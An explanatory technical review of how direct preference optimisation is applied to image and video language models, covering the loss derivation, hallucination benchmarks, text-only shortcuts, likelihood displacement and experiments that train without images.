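# Visual grounding failures in preference optimisation for multimodal and video language models

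## How preference optimisation is applied to models that see images and video

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a model learns from comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers, and the training makes answers like it more probable. Developers first used this on text-only chatbots. From 2023, researchers applied it to multimodal language models, which receive images or video as well as text, mainly to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the image or video does not support. The gains have been inconsistent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, note that replacing textual preference data with multimodal data does not reliably help and can even make hallucination worse. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, suggest a reason in the case of video. Because the training compares only answers, the model may learn a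 preferred linguistic style without correcting its errors about the visual content.

### How a picture or a clip reaches the language model

A language model takes in a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). A multimodal model adds a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors, and a connecting layer that converts these into a form the language model can process alongside text. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple version of this design for LLaVA-RLHF, an early multimodal model trained on human preferences. Its encoder is CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP produces a grid of features, and a single linear layer projects them into the space of word embeddings. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, split into patches 14 pixels wide, gives a grid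 of 24 × 24 = 576 cells. The language model then processes image and word vectors in the same way and predicts its answer one token at a time.

This design does not force the answer to depend on the image vectors, and the language half has had far more training. The original LLaVA learned from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images, whereas Sun and colleagues mention a text-only training set of more than 100 million examples.

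Models usually receive a video as a few still frames. The public leaderboard of *VideoHallucer*, a hallucination test for video models, lists 4 frames for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, 8 for Video-LLaVA, 16 for GPT-4o and 100 for VideoChatGPT, while LLaMA-VID takes one frame per second. The longest group of clips in that test averages 187 seconds, so four evenly spaced frames would be about 47 seconds apart, and the model cannot see what happens between them. More frames do not always help. *VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) starts from the observation that vision encoders often fail to distinguish clips that look different but have similar meanings. Some false answers about video therefore come from information that never reached the language model. In those cases, preference training could at best teach the model to admit that it cannot tell.

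Supervised fine-tuning comes before preference training. Each training example consists of an instruction, an image or clip, and an answer, and the training raises the probability of that answer token by token. Sun and colleagues consider this stage one source of hallucination, because whoever writes the answers does not know what the model can make out in the picture, so the model learns to assert details it may be guessing at. For LLaVA, a text-only GPT-4 wrote the answers from captions and object coordinates. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model and measures every change against a frozen copy of it, called the reference model.

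A preference pair normally consists of one image or clip, one question and two answers. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for about $3,000 from crowdworkers, who were told to pick the answer with less hallucination and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer contained any. Collections have since grown, and *MM-RLHF* (2025) contains more than 120,000 ranked pairs on images, video and safety.

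### The DPO loss

Sun and colleagues used those comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed for text in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs no separate reward model. Most of the trials on multimodal models use DPO or a variant.

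Write m for the image or video, q for the question and y for an answer. The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(m,q,y₁) − r(m,q,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Only the difference counts.

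Next, suppose a model is to earn as much reward as possible while paying a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, with a constant β setting the size of the penalty. That problem has an exact solution:

π(y|m,q) = π_ref(y|m,q) · exp( r(m,q,y)/β ) / Z(m,q).

The new probability of each answer is the reference model's probability, scaled up or down according to the reward and then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Z, the partition function, is the sum of the scaled probabilities over every answer the model could give. If there were only two answers, each with reference probability 0.5, and the reward scaled them by 3 and 1, the products would be 1.5 and 0.5, Z would be 2, and the new probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.25. A real language model has far too many possible answers to compute Z by adding them up.

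DPO gets round this by turning the equation about. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(m,q,y) = β log[ π(y|m,q) / π_ref(y|m,q) ] + β log Z(m,q).

The first term is the implicit reward: β times the log of how much more probable the answer has become since the reference model. Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The term β log Z appears once for each answer, with opposite signs, and since both answers belong to the same image and the same question it is the same number both times. It cancels. (It does not cancel when the two items of a pair carry different images, as Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out.) With y_w for the chosen answer, y_l for the rejected one and π_θ for the model in training, what remains is the loss:

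L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|m,q) / π_ref(y_w|m,q) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|m,q) / π_ref(y_l|m,q) ] ).

The text-only original is the same formula without m. Adding vision to DPO amounts, on paper, to adding one more symbol to the condition.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the predicted preferences stay the same if the reward changes by an amount that depends only on the input, because that amount cancels when two answers are compared. The comparisons therefore determine how answers about one picture rank against each other, but not how well the same answer should score with a different picture.

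Ding and colleagues use a clip in which someone puts a metal container on a wooden surface, and ask where the container is. Suppose the chosen answer is "on a wooden surface" and the rejected one, invented here, is "on a marble worktop". β is 0.1, as in *MDPO*. Suppose also that the reference model gives the true answer a log-probability of −12 and the false one −10, which makes the false answer about seven times as likely as the true one.

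| | Chosen: log-probability | Rejected: log-probability | Implicit rewards | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −12 | −10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Later, case A | −9 | −17 | +0.3 and −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Later, case B | −14 | −22 | −0.2 and −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

In case A, the true answer has become more likely and the false one much less likely, which is the intended result. Each pair's effect on the model's update is proportional to σ(rejected reward − chosen reward). For this pair, that value has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.27, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

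Case B has the same loss, but both answers have become less likely than before training, and the false one has fallen further. Wang and colleagues observed this kind of decline in the true answer's likelihood when they trained multimodal models with DPO. The loss is also the same whether the model uses the clip or the wording to tell the two answers apart. A preference based on wording, which does not depend on the image or video, is called an unconditional preference.

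### Grounding, hallucination and misalignment

An answer is visually grounded if its content depends on what the image or video shows. Grounding is easy to confuse with correctness, and the container clip helps illustrate the difference.

For a clip in which a cook puts a metal container on a wooden table, the answer "The cook sets the metal container down on a marble worktop, ready for the next step" is fluent, but it is a hallucination. The answer "metal container, is put at wood surface" is clumsy, but the clip supports every word. A model that never received the clip might still answer "on a wooden table", because containers in kitchens often stand on wooden tables. That answer is true and contains no hallucination, but it is not grounded. The same model would give the same answer for a clip with a steel counter, where it would be false. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether it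 is grounded. Somebody has to change or remove the picture and see whether the answer changes.

Ding and colleagues use the term "video-response misalignment" for a mismatch between what an answer says and what the video shows. It overlaps with hallucination, but a hallucination is a fault in something a model wrote, whereas misalignment is a relation between a text and a clip. An experimenter can therefore produce misalignment by changing only the video. For example, if an answer correctly states which step comes first, reversing the clip makes that answer wrong.

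Researchers define hallucination differently. Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers that hallucinations are inaccuracies that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports, and their instructions for an automatic judge allow general remarks about air pollution in an answer about a photograph of a smokestack. *VideoHallucer* is stricter and has a category of hallucination for statements that are true of the world but that the clip does not confirm. A model that adds correct background knowledge could therefore do well under the first definition and badly under the second.

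### What the hallucination tests count

Six tests recur in the trials. The HallusionBench figures below and the number of questions in AMBER come from a benchmark comparison in *VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Test | Size | What the model does | What scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench | 96 images, 96 questions | answers open questions | GPT-4 as judge |
| Object HalBench | 300 instances, 8 prompts | describes images | a count of objects (CHAIR) |
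| AMBER | 1,004 images, 15,220 questions | describes images, answers yes or no | word matching |
| HallusionBench | 346 images, 1,129 questions | answers questions | a language model as judge |
| VideoHallucer | 948 videos, 1,800 questions | answers yes or no, in pairs | a check of both answers |
| EventHallusion | 397 videos, 409 questions, 302 descriptions | answers yes or no, describes clips | a check of the answer; a language model for descriptions |

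MMHalBench is the benchmark to treat most carefully. Sun and colleagues wrote its questions so that a LLaVA model would get them wrong, covering twelve topics and eight question types, including counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6. Answers without a hallucination get at least 3, answers with one get less than 3, and more informative answers score higher within each range. Papers report the average rating and the share of answers with a hallucination. GPT-4 is given a list of object names and a human-written answer instead of the image. In a test on answers from two models, it agreed with people on whether a hallucination was present in 94% of cases, but Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score high. An uninformative answer with no false claim gets a 3, which is higher than the 2 given to a very informative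 answer with one mistake.

The test is also small. With 96 answers, each one accounts for about one percentage point of the hallucination rate. If the true rate is near a half, the 95% sampling margin is roughly ten points either way, so a change of two or three points is very little evidence of a real difference.

Object HalBench relies on CHAIR, a measure from 2018 that compares the objects an answer names with those in the image. The object-level score is the share of named objects that are not in the image. If a description names a dog, an umbrella, a rope and a boat, and only the boat is missing from the image, the score is one in four. The response-level score is the share of descriptions that name at least one missing object. Lower is better on both. The original CHAIR uses hand-written rules to pick out the objects, and the wording of the prompt and the length of the description can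 shift the result.

AMBER, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, avoids a language-model judge altogether. For its descriptive part, software extracts the nouns from the answer, keeps those on AMBER's list of annotated objects and computes four figures:

- CHAIR is the share of the named objects that are absent from the image.
- Cover is the share of the image's objects that the answer names.
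- Hal is the share of answers with any absent object.
- Cog is the share of named objects that annotators had listed in advance as tempting but absent.

Cover is needed because a model can lower its CHAIR score by saying less. However, the method misses invented objects that are not on the list, because it drops them before the count, and it misses wrong colours and actions for the same reason. A separate yes/no part covers attributes and relations. AMBER's combined score is the average of 1 − CHAIR and the F1 score from that part, where F1 balances precision and recall on questions whose right answer is no.

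According to *No Place to Hide* (2026), HallusionBench uses selected pairs of images and questions to separate a model's prior knowledge from the information it takes from the visual evidence. It is therefore closer to a test of grounding than a count of the objects a model gets wrong.

For video, Wang and colleagues built VideoHallucer from pairs of yes/no questions. The basic question asks about something the clip shows, and the hallucinated question includes something it does not. They report accuracy on each kind and an overall score that counts a pair only when the model answers both questions correctly. The pairing guards against models that tend to answer yes. Video-LLaVA answered 95.1% of basic questions and 20.3% of hallucinated ones correctly, and scored 17.8% overall. People scored 90%, 88.8% and 85%, respectively. *ELV-Halluc* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing because random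 guessing earns 50% on single yes/no questions but only 25% on pairs.

In the *VideoHallucer* results, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, a 2024 model trained with DPO, scored 62.5 on basic questions, 60.9 on hallucinated ones and 32.0 overall, only seven points above coin-tossing. Wang and colleagues compare it with Video-LLaVA, which had similar tuning data, and credit DPO with reducing both bias and hallucination. But the two models are not a controlled pair. The surplus of yes answers was 36 percentage points in Video-LLaVA and minus 4 in the DPO model, which was also far less accurate on the basic questions. A greater tendency to answer no may explain a good part of the difference.

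The five categories of VideoHallucer also test different abilities. On questions about objects and their relations, the image model LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.5% overall using only the middle frame, slightly more than PLLaVA, the best open video model in that comparison, scored using sixteen frames, so these questions evidently require little information about motion. The hardest category for most models covered facts that are true but not shown in the video. For the instructional videos in this category, annotators cut the last step out of the clip and asked about it, so a model relying on general knowledge would answer yes when the correct answer based on the clip is no. PLLaVA scored 9.5% in this category, compared with 60% on objects and relations.

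Scores from different papers do not always measure the same thing. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) averages the paired score over the five categories, on 976 pairs. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports the paired score for its LLaVA-based models but only the accuracy on hallucinated questions for its Qwen models. A model can raise that accuracy by answering "no" more often.

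EventHallusion tests for errors caused by a model's expectations about events. It has 109 clips that show only rare events, 193 that mix rare and common events, and 95 with questions that suggest an event the clip does not contain. A model that describes what usually happens in a kitchen or on a football pitch will fail on many of them. Papers also differ in how they score this benchmark. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance* uses only the yes/no questions, whereas *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* also uses the free descriptions, which a language model checks against the annotated event, and combines the two results into one score weighted by the number of items of each type.

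## Why the standard loss can be satisfied without the visual input

The argument that DPO training can leave visual errors in place rests partly on the mathematics of the loss, which depends only on the size of the reward difference between the two answers, whatever produced it. As that difference grows, the pair has less effect on training. The argument also assumes, on empirical grounds, that the wording of the answers often reveals which one the annotators chose, and that the model learns to use the wording before it learns to check the answers against the image.

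### Splitting the reward difference

Take a question, two answers and an image or clip m, and write Δ for the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. It has two parts:

Δ(m) = T + V(m).

T is the text-only difference, which depends on the question and the two answers but not on the image. V(m) is the visual difference, the amount that the particular image adds or subtracts. In the container example, T is how strongly the model favours "on a wooden surface" over "on a marble worktop" regardless of the clip, and V(m) is how far the clip shifts that preference.

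The loss for the pair is −log σ(T + V), so it depends only on the sum. A model with T = 3 and V = 0 has the same loss as one with T = 0 and V = 3. The loss is also the same at T = 5 and V = −2, where the visual evidence counts against the correct answer but the wording outweighs it.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied this split to text-only reward models, with the prompt in place of the image. They point out that standard training raises the sum of the two parts without guaranteeing that a given part rises. Because nearly every pair of answers occurs only once in a dataset, a reward model could fit the training data while ignoring the prompts. They replaced the prompts with others from the same dataset and rescored the answers with QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model. The reward differences stayed centred on their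 original values. This suggests that the model may rely little on the prompt, but after a swap usually neither answer addresses the prompt, so preferring the better-written one is not obviously a mistake.

Splitting a reward difference into a text-only part, T, and a visual part requires a rule for choosing T. Mao and colleagues compare a model's rewards for the same two answers under many prompts, and choose T so that the average predicted preference is exactly 50% after subtracting T from each reward difference. If three images give differences of 4, 3 and 2, then T is 3 and the visual parts are 1, 0 and −1. The plain average is also 3 here, but the two methods can give different results. With differences of 0, 0, 0 and 12, the average is still 3, which suggests a strong text-only preference even though the model is indifferent on three of the four images. The 50% rule gives a T of about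 0.7.

The result also depends on which images count as alternatives. If they all closely resemble the original, V can hardly vary and T accounts for almost all of the difference. Mao and colleagues warn that the additive form may not suit every model, and they use it to order training examples, not to score answers.

### How a text-only preference weakens the training signal

The derivative of the loss has the same size for T and for V, namely 1 − σ(T + V). This is the gradient weight from the previous section, which starts at 0.5. Suppose the model has learned a text-only difference from the wording and nothing yet from the image:

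| Text-only difference T | Loss | Gradient weight | Further fall in loss if the model learns a visual difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

At T = 3 the loss is already close to zero, and the pair affects the model's update less than a tenth as much as it did at the start. Learning to use the image would still lower the loss, but only by about a twelfth as much as at T = 0.

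Saturation does not itself favour wording, because the weight is the same for both parts. If the model learned the visual difference first, it would have little reason to learn the text-only one. The argument therefore holds only if the model learns the wording first, and frequency is one reason to expect that. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another, equally informative feature appears in only some. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly and is not confident about examples that contain only that feature. Preference data can have the same structure. Chosen answers may tend to be longer across thousands of pairs, whereas the fact that a certain container stands on wood helps with only one.

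*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simple demonstration with a small network that separates two groups of points on a plane. When horizontal position alone was enough to separate the groups, the network ignored vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position was no longer enough, the network used both.

*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in classifiers that add a score from an audio encoder to a score from a visual encoder. On VGGSound, a collection of clips selected for their sounds, the combined model was more accurate than a model with either input alone. But when Peng and colleagues froze its two encoders and trained a new classifier on each, both encoders did worse than ones trained separately, and the visual encoder fell further short. Slowing the updates of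 the stronger modality, with some added noise, improved both encoders and helped vision more. So a multimodal model can outperform single-input models while its visual encoder remains undertrained. The parallel with language models is loose because the two encoders in this study have separate parameters, whereas a multimodal language model processes image and word vectors together, and an update that changes T may also change V.

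The table also assumes that the wording favours the chosen answer in every pair. If a single cue, such as length, identifies the chosen answer in a fraction p of the pairs and the model uses nothing else, the loss is lowest when the cue produces a reward difference of ln(p/(1 − p)). For a cue that is right 80% of the time, this is 1.39. The average loss is then 0.50 and the average gradient weight is 0.32, almost two thirds of its initial value, which leaves plenty of signal for learning from the image. A difference of 3 is optimal only if the cue is right in about 95% of pairs. Even then the average weight is 0.09 rather than 0.047, because the few pairs that contradict the cue each have a weight of 0.95. Severe saturation therefore requires a very reliable cue, several weaker cues that add up, or a model that memorises individual answers. Memorisation is at least possible when training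 repeats the same data, as in *MDPO*, where Wang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs three times.

Mao and colleagues trained a small text reward model on data with such an 80% cue, where the chosen answer was longer in four out of five pairs. The prompt-free difference grew quickly in those pairs and fell in the rest. The prompt-related difference also grew, but more slowly, which fits the calculation above. When they prioritised pairs with small prompt-free differences, average accuracy on Reward-Bench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

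### What "unconditional preference" means

The precise definition concerns the change from the reference model. A preference is unconditional if the implicit reward has the form

r(m,q,y) = s(q,y) + c(m,q),

where s depends only on the question and the answer, and c is the same for every answer to a given image and question. As Rafailov and colleagues showed for any term of that kind, c has no effect on which answer the model prefers. Putting this reward into the DPO solution gives

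π_θ(y|m,q) = π_ref(y|m,q) · exp( s(q,y)/β ) / Z(m,q).

Apart from the normalising term Z, training has multiplied the probability of each answer by a factor that is the same for all images, so all the information about the image comes from the reference model.

Suppose that the reference model gives one of four answers for the clip with the wooden surface. Two are plain and two are polished, and one of each kind is true. Preference training then multiplies the probability of polished answers by 9.

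| Answer | Reference model | Factor | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | 8% | 1 | 1.4% |
| Plain, false | 32% | 1 | 5.5% |
| Polished, true | 12% | 9 | 18.6% |
| Polished, false | 48% | 9 | 74.5% |

The share of polished answers rises from 60% to 93%, but the share of false answers stays at 80%. Ding and colleagues raised this possibility for video.

A model like this still uses the visual input, because a different clip changes the reference probabilities and, with them, the model's answers. *MDPO* (Wang et al.) describes an increased tendency to answer from the question alone, but that is a separate claim about behaviour and does not follow from the definition.

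Whether the model ends up ignoring the clip depends on how much training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer. Suppose the reference model's odds of "wood" against "marble" are 1 to 7.4 for the wooden clip, as in the earlier example, and 1 to 1,000 for a clip that really shows marble. If training multiplies the odds of "wood" by 20, they become 2.7 to 1 and 1 to 50. The model now favours the right answer for both clips, because training has corrected its threshold without improving its existing ability to tell them apart. If training instead produces a text-only reward difference of 3, with β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds by e³⁰, or about ten trillion, and the model answers "wood" whatever the clip shows.

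If a model names too many objects or says "yes" too readily, an unconditional preference for shorter descriptions or for "no" will remove some false statements.

### Likelihood displacement

The loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as in the earlier worked example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers over a dataset, during training that lowers the loss.

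If training makes both answers in a pair less likely, some other answer must become more likely, because probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model places the container on a wooden surface with probability 20%, on a marble worktop with 50% and on a metal rack with 30%. After training on the pair "wood over marble", these might become 10%, 5% and 85%. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616, even though the true answer, wood, is half as likely as before and the most likely answer is now the metal rack, which is false and does not appear in the pair.

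Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced catastrophic displacement in text models by training on one-word answers to prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement. In OLMo-1B, training on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Variants of "Yes" were among the words that gained probability. Because training used only one prompt with one-word answers, conflicts between training examples cannot be the cause.

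They trace the effect to how a language model scores words, which is by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for each word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state along the difference between the two vectors. If the vectors are similar, much of what they share cancels out, and what remains may point away from the meaning of "No" and towards "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the model's internal states, summed over the words of each answer. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the least to the most similar. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with more similar pairs, and rose in the least similar groups. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because in most of the pairs both answers were refusals. Keeping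 only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links displacement to answers with similar meanings, and reports that it affects test data as well as training data.

The evidence for video is thinner. *LEANPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO training of a text model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, with that of a video model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell more steeply in the video model, and the implicit reward of the chosen answers fell when it should have held steady or risen. Wang and colleagues suggest that redundant video content makes displacement worse and that understanding video may require more capacity than the model has. The comparison does not directly support either explanation, since it consists of training curves for one model of each kind. The two models differ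 in more than the presence of video, and answer length could also matter, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. A better test would be to train the same video model twice on the same answers, once with full clips and once with single frames. The remedy proposed in *LEANPO* is to use the average log-probability per token as the reward, without a reference model.

Likelihood displacement and unconditional preference are separate problems. Training may make both the true and the false answer less likely even when the model uses the clip to tell them apart, and it may make the chosen answer more likely even when the model relies only on wording. The reward anchor in *MDPO*, an extra term that discourages falls in the chosen answer's probability, therefore cannot by itself make the answer depend on the image.

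### Which preference data invite the failure

So far the argument shows only that a model could satisfy the loss this way. Liu and colleagues likewise claim only that learning from answer pairs cannot guarantee an accurate reading of the image. Experiments such as the one in which Wang and colleagues removed the images from training are needed to test whether models actually fall short, and the answer is likely to vary with the data.

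A model is most likely to satisfy the loss without using the image when the chosen and rejected answers come from different sources. If a strong model wrote the chosen answers and a weak one wrote the rejected answers, length, vocabulary and tone may all predict the label. Automatically inserted errors can also be recognisable from the text alone, because they repeat a phrase across examples or mention something absurd for the setting, such as an elephant in a kitchen.

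Matching the two answers in length and style removes the obvious cues but leaves others. If the false answer always names the less usual object, the model can learn to prefer the usual one. If the rejected answers are typical hallucinations, which tend to name objects that are common in such scenes, it can learn the opposite rule. To prevent both, each answer must be true of some image in the data and be the chosen answer for that image. Liu and colleagues build such pairs by finding two similar images, writing a correct answer for each, and using each answer as the rejected one for the other image. A fixed preference between the two answers is then right for one image and wrong for the other.

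One possible drawback of such pairs is likelihood displacement. Results from Razin and colleagues suggest that it increases when the two answers are close in meaning. But the number of edits between two answers did not predict displacement in their tests, so a pair that differs only in "wooden" and "marble" is not necessarily similar in the way that leads to it. They tested only text, and the size of the effect for image pairs is unknown.

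A model trained on reversed preferences may also fail to learn what the designer intended. Mao and colleagues copied some of their text pairs, added a request for the shortest or longest possible answer to the prompt, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers accordingly. No fixed preference between the answers could fit both versions. Ordinary training still produced a reward model that was dominated by its prompt-free part and strongly preferred the answers people had originally rejected. Its average score on Reward-Bench was 46.4%, against 52.0% for a model trained on the original pairs alone. Mao and colleagues explain that the swapped pairs were easier to learn than the originals because length alone was enough to fit them. A pair of images could have a similar weakness if one carried an obvious mark of editing, because the model could learn to switch answers whenever the mark was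 present, without using the container's position.

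## Experiments that remove or degrade the visual input

If DPO mainly teaches a model which wording annotators prefer, deleting the images from the training data should make little difference. Wang and colleagues tested this in *MDPO*, and the claim that multimodal models learn unconditional preferences comes from their result.

### DPO with the images deleted

One experiment trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a collection of 80,000 pairs whose answers came from twelve multimodal models. One training run used ordinary DPO, and the other, DPO (No Image), left out every image, so the model could learn only from the question and the two answers. On MMHalBench, the model trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

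Wang and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs. With more pairs, standard DPO did not improve on MMHalBench, but their own method, which also compares images, did. They concluded that more data alone would not stop the model from neglecting the images.

Another explanation is that DPO had little effect on Bunny in either run. Even with the images, training raised the average MMHalBench rating only from 2.11 to 2.28, on a scale from 0 to 6, and lowered the hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, or about two answers out of 96. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of around 2, a plausible assumption on this scale, the standard error of the average is 0.2, which is more than the 0.17 gain. If neither run had much effect, their scores would be similar and would not improve with more data.

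The average also combines gains on some question types with losses on others. MMHalBench has eight question types, with twelve questions each. After DPO with images, Bunny's rating rose from 2.25 to 4.25 on questions about the environment but fell from 2.17 to 1.42 on comparisons and from 3.92 to 3.25 on attributes. A model trained without images could reach the same average with quite different strengths, but Wang and colleagues don't report ratings by question type for their model trained that way.

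The test would be more informative on data where DPO has a large effect. In *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026), ordinary DPO on a different set of pairs cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions that contained a hallucinated object from 52.7% to 27.4% on Object HalBench. On the same measure, Bunny's share went from 43.0% to 44.3%. If a run without images also roughly halved LLaVA's rate, that would be strong evidence that the images contributed little to the training.

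Such a test also needs a run with meaningless preference labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one that trained a two-billion-parameter model on randomly chosen pairs of its own answers. It concludes that one round of DPO on a model's own answers mildly reduces hallucination however the pairs are selected. This is weak evidence because the updates were small, with the loss staying between 0.64 and 0.69. But it raises the possibility that two DPO runs score alike because of an effect DPO has regardless of the preferences in the data.

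Ko and colleagues measured the learned preference itself rather than a benchmark score. They gave the model an image and a question, and computed the difference in implicit reward between the correct and the hallucinated answer with and without a helpful caption. For DPO and two of its variants, removing the caption changed this difference by close to zero in most cases, which they call context blindness. But the model still had the image, so a model that had already extracted the same facts from it would also show no change. The same calculation, applied to the image instead of the caption, would directly measure the visual difference V from the previous section.

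### Training newer models without images

Searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no paper that repeats the no-image test with DPO on a model from 2025 or 2026, and none that applies the test to video. The claim by Ding and colleagues that DPO for video is biased towards responses therefore lacks this kind of direct test.

The closest experiments on newer models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO uses no preference pairs, so the model cannot learn to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by their style. It can still earn reward without the image if it can work out or guess the answer from the question.

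Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with the real diagrams, with no diagrams, or with a plain grey canvas in place of each diagram, using three random seeds per condition. The model solved 17.5% of the test problems before training. Its accuracy rose by 23.8 percentage points with the real diagrams, 13.7 with no diagrams and 12.5 with grey canvases, so training without visual information produced more than half of the full gain. For the 7B version, training with grey canvases produced 78% of the full gain (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%).

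On the 497 problems where the original model already wrote its answers in a form the scoring program could read, training without visual information still gave about half of the gain. This suggests that the training did more than teach the model that form.

All of these models had the real diagrams at test time. When Ye and colleagues removed the test diagrams, no training condition improved the score by more than five points. The models trained without images therefore needed images at test time to benefit from their training. Likewise, the DPO (No Image) result could at most show that Bunny did not need the images during training. It could not show that the finished model ignores them.

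Ye and colleagues also tested which skills had changed. They made pairs of plots with the same question but different correct answers, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right, so a model that ignored the plot would score zero. Scores for reading the value of a point marked with an arrow rose by 14.3 points after training with real diagrams and by 13.8 after training with grey canvases. Scores for finding a point by its name and reading its coordinates rose by only 1.8 points with real diagrams and fell by 2.8 with grey canvases.

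Training on real diagrams improved the 7B model's accuracy on the named-point task by 3.5 points, with an interval that excludes zero, while the 1.2-point change after training with grey canvases could be chance. The gap is small, but it suggests that a model trained without images can recover most of a benchmark gain and still miss some of what it would have learned from them. Training on real diagrams did not always improve accuracy on named points. In two long runs with real diagrams and a trainable vision encoder, the 3B model's geometry score rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while its accuracy on named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

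The result was very different when the task required the image. Ye and colleagues generated plots and asked questions such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is, without naming the point. After 30 steps of training with the real plots, the 7B model's accuracy on crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 74.0%, and after 100 steps it reached 87.5%. Thirty steps with grey canvases produced essentially no gain in any of four runs. Adding a caption that answered the training question cut the gain from the real plots by nearly two thirds, although the images, the reward and the amount of training stayed the same. So the training algorithm can teach a model to use images if the text does not already contain the answer. This agrees with the previous section's argument that the preference data largely determine whether DPO has the same problem.

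Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, ran similar experiments on the same model family. They replaced the training diagrams with blank images or with diagrams from other problems, and accuracy on normal problems still rose. In some cases the model trained on corrupted data did better than the one trained normally, although normal training gave the 3B model its best average. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models rely more heavily on text. The results of Ye and colleagues make that conclusion less certain, because the gains in their experiment largely disappeared without the test images.

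Text-only training can also improve performance on image tasks by improving the model's reasoning. *Magistral* (2025) reports reinforcement learning on text alone for two Mistral models that already had vision encoders. Scores rose by 5% on MMMU, a test of questions about images from academic subjects, and by 12% on a harder version, MMMU-Pro-Vision. The largest improvements were on scientific questions that require reasoning in text. A gain without training images therefore need not come from a superficial preference for certain wording.

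### Distorted and contradictory inputs

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, degraded the images at test time instead. They added severe noise to 100 images and found that a preference-trained model's performance differed by only 9% from its performance on the originals. An attention map showed that the model gave most weight to the surroundings of the object in question. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised text preferences more than it had learned to connect text with images.

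They do not name the model they tested or report its result before preference training, and both omissions weaken the conclusion. If noise had reduced the model's performance by 20% before preference training and 9% afterwards, the training would have made its answers less dependent on the image. If the drop was 9% both times, the training did not change that dependence. The drop may also have been small because the questions were easy to guess, or because the objects were still recognisable under the noise.

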